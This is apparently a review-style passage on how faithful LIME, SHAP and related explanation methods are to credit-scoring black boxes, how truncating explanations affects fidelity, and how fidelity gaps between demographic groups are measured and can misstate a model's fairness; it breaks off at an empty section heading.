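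LIME's fidelity error was higher than the solver's in 56 of the 160 cases. The solver's explanation also uses five coefficients, so LIME could have returned it, and LIME's shortcuts raised its error in these cases. Some of the increase may come from its selection routine and some from its default weights, which differ from the measure used in the test. Overfitting had little effect on the results. For the three methods limited to five coefficients, fidelity error on fresh samples stayed within 0.005 of the error on the samples used for fitting.

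LIME had a higher relevance error than the solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on Medical Charges. At the median, its error was 1.3 times as large. On Nomao, the network gave a different answer in about two-fifths of the nearby cases that LIME's explanations treated as equivalent to the query point. These averages cover only ten cases per dataset, and the errors vary widely (on Credit Approval, LIME's average error of 0.043 has a standard deviation of 0.047). The test also favours anchored methods, because the link between fidelity and relevance depends on anchoring. Koriche and colleagues left out KernelSHAP on the grounds that it gives every feature a value, but with its feature limit switched on, KernelSHAP meets both of their requirements and would have been a closer rival than LIME.

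They also varied k from 1 to 8 on four datasets. The relevance error of the anchored explanations fell with every added feature, although the looser bound would have allowed it to rise. LIME's error was higher at every k, and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, it did not fall steadily. At k = 8 it was about four times the solver's.

### When a feature can go without loss

Dropping a feature does not reduce fidelity if the black box does not depend on it. Analysts often look for such features by averaging the absolute SHAP attributions over a dataset and discarding the features with the lowest averages. But Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that the black box can depend even on a feature whose attribution is zero for every person in the data.

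For example, a hypothetical lender has four branches, and its applicants have four types of job, numbered 1 to 4. Each branch serves two neighbouring job types (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 1), and the eight resulting combinations of branch and job type are equally common. The black box also scores the other eight combinations, which never occur.

| Black box's score | Job types 1 and 3 | Job types 2 and 4 |
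|---|---|---|
| Combinations that occur | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Combinations that never occur | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Among real applicants, job type alone determines the score, and the average score is 0.60. To calculate job type's attribution for an applicant with job type 1, SHAP averages the effects of adding it before and after the branch. When SHAP adds job type first, it fills in the branch from other applicants. Half of the resulting combinations never occur among real applicants, and the average score falls by 0.10, to (0.70 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.50. When SHAP adds job type after the branch, the score rises by 0.10, from 0.60 to 0.70. The two effects cancel, so job type gets an attribution of zero. The branch gets the whole +0.10, although it makes no difference to the scores of real applicants with the same job type. An analyst who kept only the features with large attributions would discard job type.

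To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the data independently before calculating the attributions, so that the average covers every combination of values. In the example, job type has an attribution of ±0.20 in the combinations that never occur, which raises its average absolute attribution from zero to 0.10. They prove that a feature's SHAP values are zero across all combinations exactly when the black box's output does not depend on that feature for any of them. If the average is small but not zero, removing the feature can have only a small effect. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, however poorly it approximates the true SHAP values.

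With the shuffled average, a lender can safely remove features that barely affect the score, which may take it from thirty features to twenty-five. Getting down to four usually means removing features that do affect the score, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

### Attributions that add up and still predict badly

Keeping all the features does not ensure high fidelity either. Local accuracy makes a SHAP explanation match the black box when no features are known and when all of them are, but it does not guarantee a match when only some are known. In the earlier two-feature example, the average score was 0.60 and debt had an attribution of −0.13, which implies a score of 0.47 when only debt is known. The black box's average in that case was 0.50. This error is small, but it can grow when there are many features.

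In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measured how faithful explanations were to a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. They replaced random sets of words with a placeholder and compared the model's scores with those implied by each explanation. They measured the match with R², which is negative when an explanation does worse than always giving the average score. Their method, SPEX, builds a surrogate that includes interactions, which are effects that depend on several words at once.

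| Words in review | SHAP | LIME | SPEX | Terms in the SPEX surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 370 |
| 128–255 | −3.94 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 114 |
| 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |

For reviews of more than a thousand words, SHAP's attributions predicted the model's response to missing words far worse than a constant would have. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output, not to predict it for other inputs. The test is also a poor fit for SHAP because random masks hide about half of the words, while KernelSHAP gives the most weight to masks that hide nearly all of them or nearly none. Estimating more than a thousand attributions from a limited sample may add error too. The problem would probably be much milder for a credit model with thirty features. Still, even if an applicant's attributions add up exactly to her own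 score, that doesn't show how well they predict any other score.

### Buying fidelity with a richer surrogate

An analyst who wants higher fidelity can change the form of the surrogate instead of adding features. SPEX, for example, includes interactions between features. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word a single number treat both "never" and "fails" as positive, while SPEX identifies the double negative. But its surrogates are long, averaging about 370 terms for reviews of 8 to 15 words. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting interactions by hand can be slow.

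In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) replace LIME's straight lines with lines that can bend. Their method, HF-LIME, might show that each year at an address adds 0.06 to the score up to the third year and nothing after that, where LIME would give a single slope. HF-LIME also draws its altered copies close to the query point, while LIME draws them widely and gives the distant ones less weight. Across five datasets, three kinds of black box and six neighbourhood sizes, HF-LIME's typical error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's.

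Much of that improvement comes from the sampling rather than the bends. LEMON, an older method that draws copies in the same way but fits an ordinary linear model, already had 47% lower error than LIME. The evaluation also drew its cases the way HF-LIME and LEMON do, which puts LIME at a disadvantage. On the credit dataset with a neural network, at LIME's default neighbourhood size, the error was 0.650 with LIME, 0.321 with LEMON and 0.308 with HF-LIME. The bends helped more with a random forest on the same data, reducing the error from 0.145 to 0.090. A lender could therefore get much of the extra fidelity by changing only the sampling, which leaves the explanation as easy to read as before.

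*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares a linear model, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree as surrogates for a black-box neural network with four hidden layers. A neural decision tree replaces yes-or-no splits with gradual transitions that the software can fine-tune. The table gives the R² of each surrogate on four of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
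|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |

The linear model had the lowest fidelity on six of the eight datasets, but on Ames Housing it beat both trees. A richer surrogate improves fidelity if its form suits the black box, which an analyst cannot know without testing. Richer surrogates can also give less stable explanations. On Digits, the similarity between repeated explanations of the same case dropped from 0.980 with the linear model to 0.816 with the neural tree.

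The paper argues that neural trees stay readable because a user can trace a case from root to leaf. That path determines the output in an ordinary tree, but in a neural tree with gradual splits, an applicant just above a threshold falls partly on both sides of it. The output then mixes several leaves, and the path shows only part of the calculation. Shrestha and colleagues likewise state that their bending lines are about as interpretable as straight ones. Neither paper tested its explanations on readers.

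The number of features does not fully measure how much a reader has to take in. A linear explanation with four features has four slopes, while a piecewise linear one with the same number of features may have eight or more, plus the points where the slopes change. The extra detail does not always make an explanation harder to use. An applicant could find "Nothing changes after the third year" more helpful than an average slope that is wrong for everybody.

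### Whether readers understand short explanations better

The usual argument for limiting explanations to four or five features comes from psychology. Koriche and colleagues cite classic studies in which people could hold about seven items in short-term memory but could work with only four or five if the items interacted. Those studies concern memory and reasoning in general, but only a few experiments have varied the length of explanations to find out whether a four-feature one helps someone understand a model.

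*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either could or couldn't see its coefficients. The two-feature and eight-feature models made functionally identical predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

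People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow the model more closely when that would have helped them. Seeing the coefficients also made participants worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, such as on an apartment with an unusual number of bathrooms for its size. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted them from the apartment's odd details. These participants saw the model itself. If they had instead seen a two-feature surrogate of an eight-feature model, they might have become good at predicting the surrogate but worse at predicting the model.

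In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the number and length of logical rules, how often conditions recurred, and how many newly defined concepts a reader had to track. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether it would change if one fact were different. More complex rules took longer to use, and new concepts slowed people down most. The effects on accuracy were less clear, so the main benefit of shorter rules on these tasks was speed.

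A smaller experiment, by contrast, favours longer explanations. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender that differed in how truthfully they described the system and how much of it they covered. More complete explanations gave people a more accurate picture of how the recommender worked, and participants thought them worth the effort of reading. Greatly simplified explanations increased mental effort and reduced trust. The sample is small, so the result is only suggestive, but it is one of the few that bear directly on leaving information out.

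Asking readers which explanation they prefer is a poor way to choose k. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Those explanations were prose, not lists of features, but longer lists could mislead readers in the same way.

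US credit rules set or recommend lengths for explanations without citing any such experiment. Besides its advice about four reasons, the official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender using a scoring system may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, allows at most four key factors that hurt the score to be listed when a consumer gets a credit score, with an exception that can add the number of recent credit inquiries.

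A notice under Regulation B can contain even less than a four-feature surrogate. The regulation's commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Such a notice has no coefficients, so the applicant cannot use it to predict how any change would affect her score, and the experiments on guessing a model's predictions hardly apply to her. She needs the notice to list the right reasons, and whether four are enough depends on the rest of her application.

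In the earlier example, four features lowered Elena's score by 0.29 in total, and a notice with four reasons would name all of them. If 29 features had each lowered her score by 0.01, the total would be the same, but four reasons would account for only 0.04 of it. Both notices would be equally easy to read, but only the first would list everything that counted against her. She could fix all four problems in the second and the lender would still refuse her.

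## How fidelity gaps are measured and why they matter

A lender that limits its explanations to four features can check whether they are less faithful for some groups of applicants by calculating fidelity separately for each group. The size of the gap, and even which group has lower fidelity, can depend on how the lender measures agreement between the surrogate and the black box and on which inputs it uses to compare them.

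### Two measures of the gap

Balagopalan and colleagues define two measures. Let F be the surrogate's fidelity over all the cases and F_g its fidelity over the cases in group g. The maximum gap from the average is the most by which the overall figure overstates fidelity for any group:

maximum gap = largest value of (F − F_g) over all the groups

The mean gap between groups is the average absolute difference over all pairs of groups. G groups form G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so

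mean gap = 2 / [G(G − 1)] · Σ |F_g − F_h|

where the sum includes each pair once. Suppose a lender tests a surrogate on 1,000 applicants from three groups.

| Group | Applicants | Same decision from both models |
|---|---|---|
| X | 700 | 96% |
| Y | 250 | 90% |
| Z | 50 | 70% |

Overall fidelity is 0.70 × 96 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.05 × 70 = 93.2%, so the maximum gap is 93.2 − 70 = 23.2 points. The differences between the three pairs of groups are 6, 26 and 20 points, so the mean gap is 17.3 points.

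The two measures can differ greatly if the worst-served group is also the largest, because the overall average is then close to that group's fidelity. If a surrogate matches 80% of decisions for a group of 900 and 100% for a group of 100, the mean gap is 20 points, but overall fidelity is 82%, so the maximum gap is only 2 points. With two groups, the maximum gap equals the mean gap multiplied by the better-served group's share of the cases.

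This relation can show which group is worse off. When Balagopalan and colleagues used LIME to explain a neural network's predictions on the Adult census data, the explanations' accuracy differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and accuracy for the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below the average. The better-served sex must therefore have made up about a third of the cases. Women make up about a third of that dataset, so the explanations were less faithful for men.

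Neither measure shows how high fidelity is. A surrogate that matches 60% of decisions in every group has no gap, while one that matches 99% in one group and 95% in another has a gap of 4 points but much higher fidelity in both. A lender that reports a gap should also report the fidelity for each group.

### Accuracy, AUROC and mean residual

Both formulas need a way to score agreement. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) adopts both measures and scores agreement by accuracy, the share of cases in which the surrogate and the black box reach the same decision. Balagopalan and colleagues also used AUROC and the mean residual. AUROC here is the chance that the surrogate scores a random applicant approved by the black box higher than a random applicant refused by the black box. The mean residual is the average of the surrogate's score minus the black box's.

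Which group is worse off can depend on which of these fidelity scores is used. In an invented example, groups A and B each have five applicants, and the black box gives both groups the same five scores. It approves anyone who scores at least 0.50.

| Black box's score | Surrogate's score, group A | Surrogate's score, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
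| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In group A, the surrogate scores everyone 0.08 too high. In group B, it scores four people slightly too high and one person 0.20 too low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the 0.50 cutoff | 60% | 80% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Mean residual | +0.08 | 0 |
| Mean absolute residual | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Group A has lower accuracy because the extra 0.08 pushes two refused applicants over the cutoff, but group B has lower AUROC because one approved applicant falls below two refused ones, while the order in group A is perfect. The mean absolute residual, which ignores the direction of each error, is the same for both groups. Accuracy at the lender's actual cutoff is probably the most relevant of these measures for someone who uses the explanation to understand an approval or refusal, though it can change a great deal if the lender moves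 the cutoff.

Fidelity measures can disagree just as much on real data. The 20.6-point gap on the census data shrinks to 3.0 points when measured by AUROC and 0.8 points by mean residual. This may be because many men's scores lie close to 0.5, where a small error can change the decision.

A gap in AUROC also means something different from a gap in accuracy. Zewe (2022), in an MIT news article about the study, *In bias we trust?*, writes that a 7% gap between racial groups on the law-school records means the approximations were wrong 7% more often for some groups. That is a fair description of the accuracy gaps of 7.3 and 7.4 points for the neural network's two global surrogates, but it would be wrong for LIME's 6.6-point gap in AUROC, because AUROC depends on the order of the students' scores rather than the number of wrong decisions.

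The maximum gap can also be negative when fidelity is measured by AUROC. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies, but overall AUROC depends partly on how people from different groups are ranked against each other. If a surrogate scores everyone in one group too high, it can rank the applicants within each group perfectly and still rank the combined applicants badly. Every group's AUROC is then higher than the overall AUROC.

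### Rare outcomes and small groups

A poor surrogate can still score high on accuracy, its rate of agreement with the black box, if the black box gives nearly everyone the same prediction. The logistic regression that Balagopalan and colleagues trained on hospital records predicted survival for 96% of test patients, so a surrogate that always predicted survival would have agreed with it 96% of the time. A decision tree trained to imitate this black box had a fidelity gap between the sexes of 1.2 points by accuracy and 8.1 points by AUROC.

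AUROC exposes the problem because it depends on how the surrogate ranks the few patients whom the black box expects to die. The result therefore also depends heavily on those patients. The black box predicted death for only about 85 of the roughly 2,100 patients in the test set, or roughly 40 of each sex.

The law-school records are even more lopsided, since 95% of the students passed the bar exam. Black boxes trained on the original data predicted failure for fewer than 1% of students, and the AUROC results varied widely from run to run. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore resampled the training data so that half of the cases were failures. For the decision tree that imitated the neural network, resampling reduced the mean fidelity gap between racial groups from 21.7 to 5.8 points by AUROC but increased it from 3.9 to 7.4 points by accuracy.

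If a black box gives everyone the same prediction, a surrogate can match its predictions perfectly without explaining anything. When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only the features unrelated to race in the law-school data, every model predicted a single outcome, so the gaps were zero and the explanations were trivial. But rare outcomes do not account for all the gaps. On the law-school and criminal-justice data, resampling the outcomes for both the black box and the global surrogates left gaps of similar size.

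Chance alone also produces a measured gap when a group is small. Suppose a surrogate's true fidelity is 90% for two groups, and the lender tests it on 1,000 people from one and 50 from the other. The measured fidelities will differ by about 3.5 points on average, in one direction or the other. Groups defined by more than one attribute, such as Black women, are even smaller, so Balagopalan and colleagues left them out.

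Their reported uncertainties may not fully account for chance. They give standard deviations over five replications, but the logistic regression's own accuracy on hospital records had a standard deviation of 0.0 points. This suggests that all five replications used the same test patients, in which case the standard deviations do not include variation from the choice of test patients. They also test whether each gap exceeds zero. An absolute difference cannot be negative, so if the test used absolute gaps, any five nonzero values would give p = 1/32, or about 0.03, and count as significant. A stricter check would shuffle the group labels many times and count how often a gap as large as the real one appears.

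### Scoring only at the query point

For local explanations, Balagopalan and colleagues compared the surrogate with the black box only at the query point, not on the altered copies. Because of local accuracy, full SHAP has a gap of zero for any black box. This is not evidence that SHAP explains everyone equally well, because a method that returned the black box's score for each applicant as a constant, and listed no reasons, would also have a gap of zero.

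Balagopalan and colleagues found a similar result for LIME. When LIME spread its copies at the widest settings they tested, its fidelity was close to 100% for every case. They explain that most copies were then so far from the query point that they counted for very little in the fit, so the surrogate could match the query point. Such a surrogate scores almost perfectly but may still be a poor guide to how the black box responds when an applicant's circumstances change.

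Testing surrogates only at the query point can hide a gap between groups. Amara's and Daniel's surrogates both nearly matched the network there, but only Amara's still nearly matched it after a change to the main reason. If one group mostly received explanations like hers and another mostly received explanations like his, the measured gap would be 0.01 at the query point and 0.18 after the change.

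Exact attributions can also be misreported more often for some groups than for others when they are turned into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested five language models that wrote explanations from SHAP values. The models sometimes described a feature's typical effect instead of the effect given by its SHAP value. A model might, for example, write that a long credit history helped an applicant when its SHAP value was negative. The feature values that led to such mistakes were more common in some groups than in others, so the errors fell unequally even when the language model had no information about anyone's group.

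### Testing nearby inputs and omitted features

An analyst can instead measure disagreement over a neighbourhood, using altered copies of each application. The copies need no group labels, because the analyst calculates one fidelity score for each real applicant and then averages the scores by group. Fidelity can look much lower on this kind of test. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's median R² over the neighbourhood was 0.545, which means the surrogate at the median left nearly half of the variation in the black box's scores unexplained. R² was below 0.5 for 20.3% of explanations.

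R² can mislead in comparisons between groups because it measures error relative to how much the black box's scores vary nearby. Suppose the scores have a variance of 0.0002 around one group's applicants, and the surrogate's average squared error there is 0.0001. Around another group's applicants, the variance is 0.01 and the error is 0.0025. R² is 0.50 for the first group and 0.75 for the second, even though the error is 25 times larger for the second. A gap in R² may therefore arise because the black box's scores barely vary around one group's applicants.

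Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, test the features that an explanation leaves out. They take the k features with the largest attributions (five in their experiments), add a little random noise to all the others, and record how far the black box's output moves. They do this 1,000 times for each case x:

prediction gap = average of |B(x) − B(x̃)|

where x̃ is the case with the noise added. A large value means that the explanation missed features to which the black box is sensitive. On this test SHAP differed significantly between groups in three of six settings, despite its perfect score at the query point.

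The test uses the surrogate's ranking of the features but not its scores, which suits a denial notice because the notice lists reasons without numbers. But adding small amounts of noise measures how sensitive the black box is to a feature, which can differ greatly from how much the feature contributed to a decision. Elena's two-feature explanation left out the age of her oldest account, which had lowered her score by 0.07. Without that, she would have scored 0.51 and got the loan. Yet noise with one-tenth of the feature's normal spread would typically move her score by only about 0.007.

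A difference between groups on this test may also come from the black box. If its scores change more steeply around one group's applicants, noise changes those applicants' scores more, even when the explanation lists the best possible five features.

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) apply related tests to language models. They remove the words an explanation ranks highest, or keep only those words, and check how the prediction changes. Because deleting words can leave unnatural sentences, they also use versions of these tests that partly mask each word. All six explanation methods they tested, including LIME and SHAP, could show significant gender differences on every metric.

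Some datasets consist of sentence pairs that are identical except for words such as "she" and "he", so a difference in scores within a pair can only come from gender. Loan data rarely allow such a clean comparison, because two groups of applicants usually also differ in income and debt. A lender that finds a fidelity gap therefore knows that one group gets worse explanations, which is enough to justify concern, but doesn't know why.

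### How a surrogate can misstate a model's fairness

Unequal errors also affect anyone who uses a surrogate to judge whether the black box treats groups equally. A common yardstick is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in a model's average prediction. Let D_B be the black box's average score in group 1 minus its average score in group 0, and let D_E be the same difference for the surrogate. Let r₁ and r₀ be the mean residuals in the two groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

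D_E − D_B = r₁ − r₀

The proof takes three steps. By definition, the surrogate's score for any case is the black box's score plus the residual: E(x) = B(x) + r(x). Averaging over each group gives

mean of E in group 1 = mean of B in group 1 + r₁

mean of E in group 0 = mean of B in group 0 + r₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives D_E = D_B + (r₁ − r₀), which is the theorem.

Balagopalan and colleagues state the result for surrogates trained to imitate the black box closely, but the proof holds for any two models, local or global, as long as all the averages use the same cases and the same kind of output. When they checked it on decision trees, the two sides of the equation had a correlation of 1, as the proof guarantees.

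A surrogate can make a black box look less fair than it is. In the example with ten applicants, the black box gives groups A and B identical scores, so its parity gap is zero. The surrogate's gap is 0.08, which equals the difference between the groups' mean residuals. The distortion is far larger for decisions. The black box approves 40% of each group, while the surrogate approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so an auditor who saw only the surrogate would wrongly report a 60-point gap in approval rates.

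A surrogate can also hide a real gap between groups. Suppose the black box's average score is 0.62 in group 1 and 0.50 in group 0. If the surrogate scores group 1 too low by 0.04 on average and group 0 too high by 0.05, its averages are 0.58 and 0.55, and the gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03. A company could choose such a surrogate on purpose to make an unfair model look fair, which researchers call fairwashing, but a surrogate can also hide the gap without anyone intending it.

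High fidelity in each group protects an auditor from this, but high average fidelity does not. A group's mean residual is never larger than its mean absolute residual, so the surrogate's parity gap can differ from the black box's by at most the sum of the two groups' mean absolute residuals. For yes-or-no decisions, this limit is the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. In the first section's example, the surrogate disagreed with the network for 5% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one. Its average fidelity was 91.5%, yet it could have misstated the gap in approval rates by as much as 45 percentage points.

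The theorem concerns signed errors, which can cancel. Suppose a surrogate scores half the men 0.01 too high and half 0.01 too low, and half the women 0.20 too high and half 0.20 too low. Both mean residuals are zero, so the surrogate reproduces the parity gap in scores exactly, but its typical error is 20 times larger for women. Equal mean residuals are enough for an auditor who only wants the difference in average scores, but they are of little use to a woman who wants to know why the lender refused her.

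The census data may contain a milder version of this. The gap in mean residuals was 0.8 points, so LIME's surrogates reproduced the difference in average scores between men and women almost exactly. However, the gap in accuracy was 20.6 points.

A surrogate may also preserve one kind of fairness and distort another. Equal opportunity, for example, compares approval rates only among people who would repay. As Balagopalan and colleagues note, the corresponding theorem would use only those people's residuals, and their mean residuals can differ between groups even if the mean residuals over all group members do not.

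An auditor who can run the black box on applicants with known group membership can compute D_B directly from its outputs, without the surrogate. The danger is greatest for outsiders who receive only explanations. Even from a surrogate with no residuals, they could learn only about outcomes. Popoola and Sheppard argue that after-the-fact explanation methods cannot certify that a model reasons the same way about different groups. Regulation does little to address differences in the explanations themselves. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of some decisions but, as *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* points out, does not mention differences between social groups.

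### A simulated admissions office

Balagopalan and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how unequal fidelity might affect decisions. In it, a law-school admissions officer sees a black box's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, together with an explanation. The officer does not know the applicant's sex and admits people who seem likely to pass. Balagopalan and colleagues chose to compare men and women because the two pass at equal rates in the data. They assumed that the officer decides correctly with these probabilities:

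| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Black box is right | 0.9281 | 0.90 |
| Black box is wrong | 0.6497 | 0.68 |

A faithful explanation makes the admissions officer more likely to follow the black box, which helps when the black box is right and hurts when it is wrong. The simulation kept average fidelity at 85%, varied the maximum fidelity gap from 0 to 15 points, and was run 20 times. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the officer's accuracy. More than 60,000 people apply to US law schools in a typical year, and the unfairness of the explanations alone would lead to an estimated 200-plus wrong decisions.

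A short calculation shows where a number of this size could come from. If the black box is right for a share a of applicants and the explanation is faithful for a share f, the officer's accuracy is

a · (0.90 + 0.0281f) + (1 − a) · (0.68 − 0.0303f)

Suppose 30,000 men and 30,000 women apply, the black box is right for 95% of each, and the fidelity gap is at its maximum of 15 points. Fidelity is then 70% for one sex and 100% for the other. The officer makes 2,801 wrong decisions about the sex with lower fidelity and 2,575 about the other, a difference of 226. With no gap, the officer would make 2,688 wrong decisions about each. The total is 5,376 in both cases, so on these assumptions the gap shifts about 113 errors from one sex to the other without adding any. The figure of over 200 is therefore better read as a difference between the sexes than as extra mistakes.

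Most of this difference comes from the assumption that an unfaithful explanation lowers the officer's accuracy from 0.9281 to 0.90 when the black box is right. If it lowered accuracy to 0.80 instead, the difference between the sexes would be about 1,080 wrong decisions. If unfaithful explanations did no harm in these cases, the worse-served sex would have about 14 fewer wrong decisions than the other, because unfaithful explanations would still help the officer catch the black box's mistakes.

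That number did not come from an experiment. The two probabilities for faithful explanations come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), in which online workers judged whether beer reviews were positive. They had help from a model that classified 84% of the reviews correctly, and LIME highlighted the words behind its predictions. The highlights made workers more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 0.88 with highlights and 0.89 with only the model's confidence, which was not a significant difference.

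That experiment did not vary LIME's fidelity, so Balagopalan and colleagues assumed plausible probabilities for unfaithful explanations. In a related comparison, highlights selected by a person did not lead to significantly better decisions than those selected by LIME. This comparison did not test fidelity either, but it suggests that better-looking explanations may change decisions very little.

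The probabilities also fit law-school admissions poorly. The simulated officer is correct about 91% of the time. But 95% of the students in the data passed, so an officer who ignored both models and admitted everyone would do better. Balagopalan and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say it needs testing with real users.

### Experiments with people

Later work gives some support to the idea that people understand a model less well when its explanations are less faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. The highlight covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the region that determined the classification. The curves were abstract, so participants could not rely on common sense.

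| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The drop from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, the drop from 85% to 70% was significant, and the data ruled out a large drop from 70% to 55%. This pattern conflicts with the simulation, in which every lost point of fidelity does the same damage. If the pattern holds more widely, a 15-point gap between groups at 85% and 70% would matter more than the same gap between groups at 70% and 55%, where explanations are of little use to either group. However, these percentages measure overlap with a region rather than agreement between outputs, so they do not translate directly into a surrogate's fidelity.

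Readers may not notice that they have a poor explanation. The participants' ratings of the explanations tracked how well they predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. An officer who received worse explanations for one group might therefore have no reason to treat those explanations with more caution.

Balagopalan and colleagues cite *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) in support of one of their assumed probabilities, but that study of 327 participants found a more complicated effect on trust. With a moderately accurate classifier, low-fidelity explanations reduced trust and high-fidelity ones did not. With a highly accurate classifier, both kinds reduced trust. Baer and colleagues describe three earlier experiments in which deliberately wrong explanations made people perform worse on tasks such as identifying birds. Those results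 support the direction of the simulation's main assumption, but completely wrong explanations are a much stronger treatment than a small loss of fidelity.

Other experiments examine fairness without varying fidelity. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people recognise unfairness when a model used a protected feature directly, but had no significant effect on perceived fairness when the model used a proxy for it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) gave participants explanations of a model's fairness while they made simulated parole decisions. Their overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. They were correct in 62.8% of their positive predictions, compared with 53.5% for people who had the model without those explanations.

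No published experiment appears to have given real decision makers more faithful explanations for one group than for another and then compared their decisions about the two groups. Zewe reported in 2022 that the MIT researchers planned to study how fidelity gaps affect real-world decisions, and Dai and colleagues called for studies with human subjects the same year. Popoola and Sheppard, who reviewed more than 300 publications, write that no existing metric measures whether different groups can understand and act on their explanations equally well. Researchers could test the effect directly by matching applications from two groups, randomly choosing which group gets the more faithful explanations, and counting the wrong decisions about each.

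## Why removing features can widen the gap between groups

Cutting an explanation from thirty features to four usually lowers its fidelity, but the loss does not have to fall more heavily on one group of applicants than on another. The argument that it will do so rests on four premises:

- The removed features carried part of the black box's output.
- That part differs between the groups, in its average or in how much it varies.
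- The remaining features do not make up for it.
- The errors do not cancel out, and the fidelity measure registers them.

If any of these fails, a shorter explanation may leave the gap unchanged or narrow it. The derivations and invented examples below are original, except where they build on a named source.

### Features that matter to few applicants

Dropping a feature does not reduce the surrogate's fidelity if the black box ignores that feature. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that an attribution of zero for every real applicant does not prove the black box ignores it. A feature with a small average attribution can also have a large effect on a few people.

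Suppose 2% of applicants have a foreign credit history, which lowers their scores by 0.20. The feature's average absolute attribution is only 0.008, less than that of a feature that moves every score up or down by 0.01. An analyst who ranks features by this average would drop foreign credit history first. The surrogate would then score the 2% too high by 0.196 and everyone else too low by 0.004. If nearly all of the 2% belong to one group, that group would have nearly all of the large errors.

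### The gap for a linear black box

The effect of dropping features is easiest to calculate for a black box that adds up its features:

B(x) = c + Σ b_j x_j

Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives feature j a SHAP attribution of b_j(x_j − m_j), where b_j is the feature's coefficient and m_j is its average.

Suppose the lender truncates every explanation to the same few features. As in Elena's case, the residual is minus the sum of the dropped attributions:

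r(x) = −Σ b_j (x_j − m_j), summed over the dropped features

Averaging this over group A and over group B and subtracting gives the signed gap. Both groups share the same m_j, which therefore drops out:

r_A − r_B = −Σ b_j d_j, summed over the dropped features

where d_j is the average of feature j in group A minus its average in group B. A dropped feature adds to the signed gap only if the black box uses it and the groups differ in their averages. By the parity theorem, the same sum is the amount by which the surrogate misstates the black box's demographic parity gap.

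Similarly, for any black box, the signed gap is the negative of the sum of the group differences in the dropped attributions. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in the SHAP documentation, calculates these differences for each feature to find the sources of a black box's parity gap. A lender could use the same differences to calculate the signed gap before dropping any features.

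One of the tutorial's simulations shows how a gap could appear where the black box has none. A model predicts loan defaults from job history, reported income, credit inquiries, late payments and a shopping score that is correlated with sex. The simulated records understate women's job histories, which raises their predicted risk. They also understate how often women default, and the model reflects this through the shopping score, which lowers their predicted risk. The two biases offset each other, so the predictions show no measurable difference between men and women, although the attributions for both features differ clearly by sex. A truncated explanation that kept job history and dropped the shopping score would make the model look biased against women. If it kept the shopping score and dropped job history instead, the model would look biased in their favour.

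### Three features and two groups

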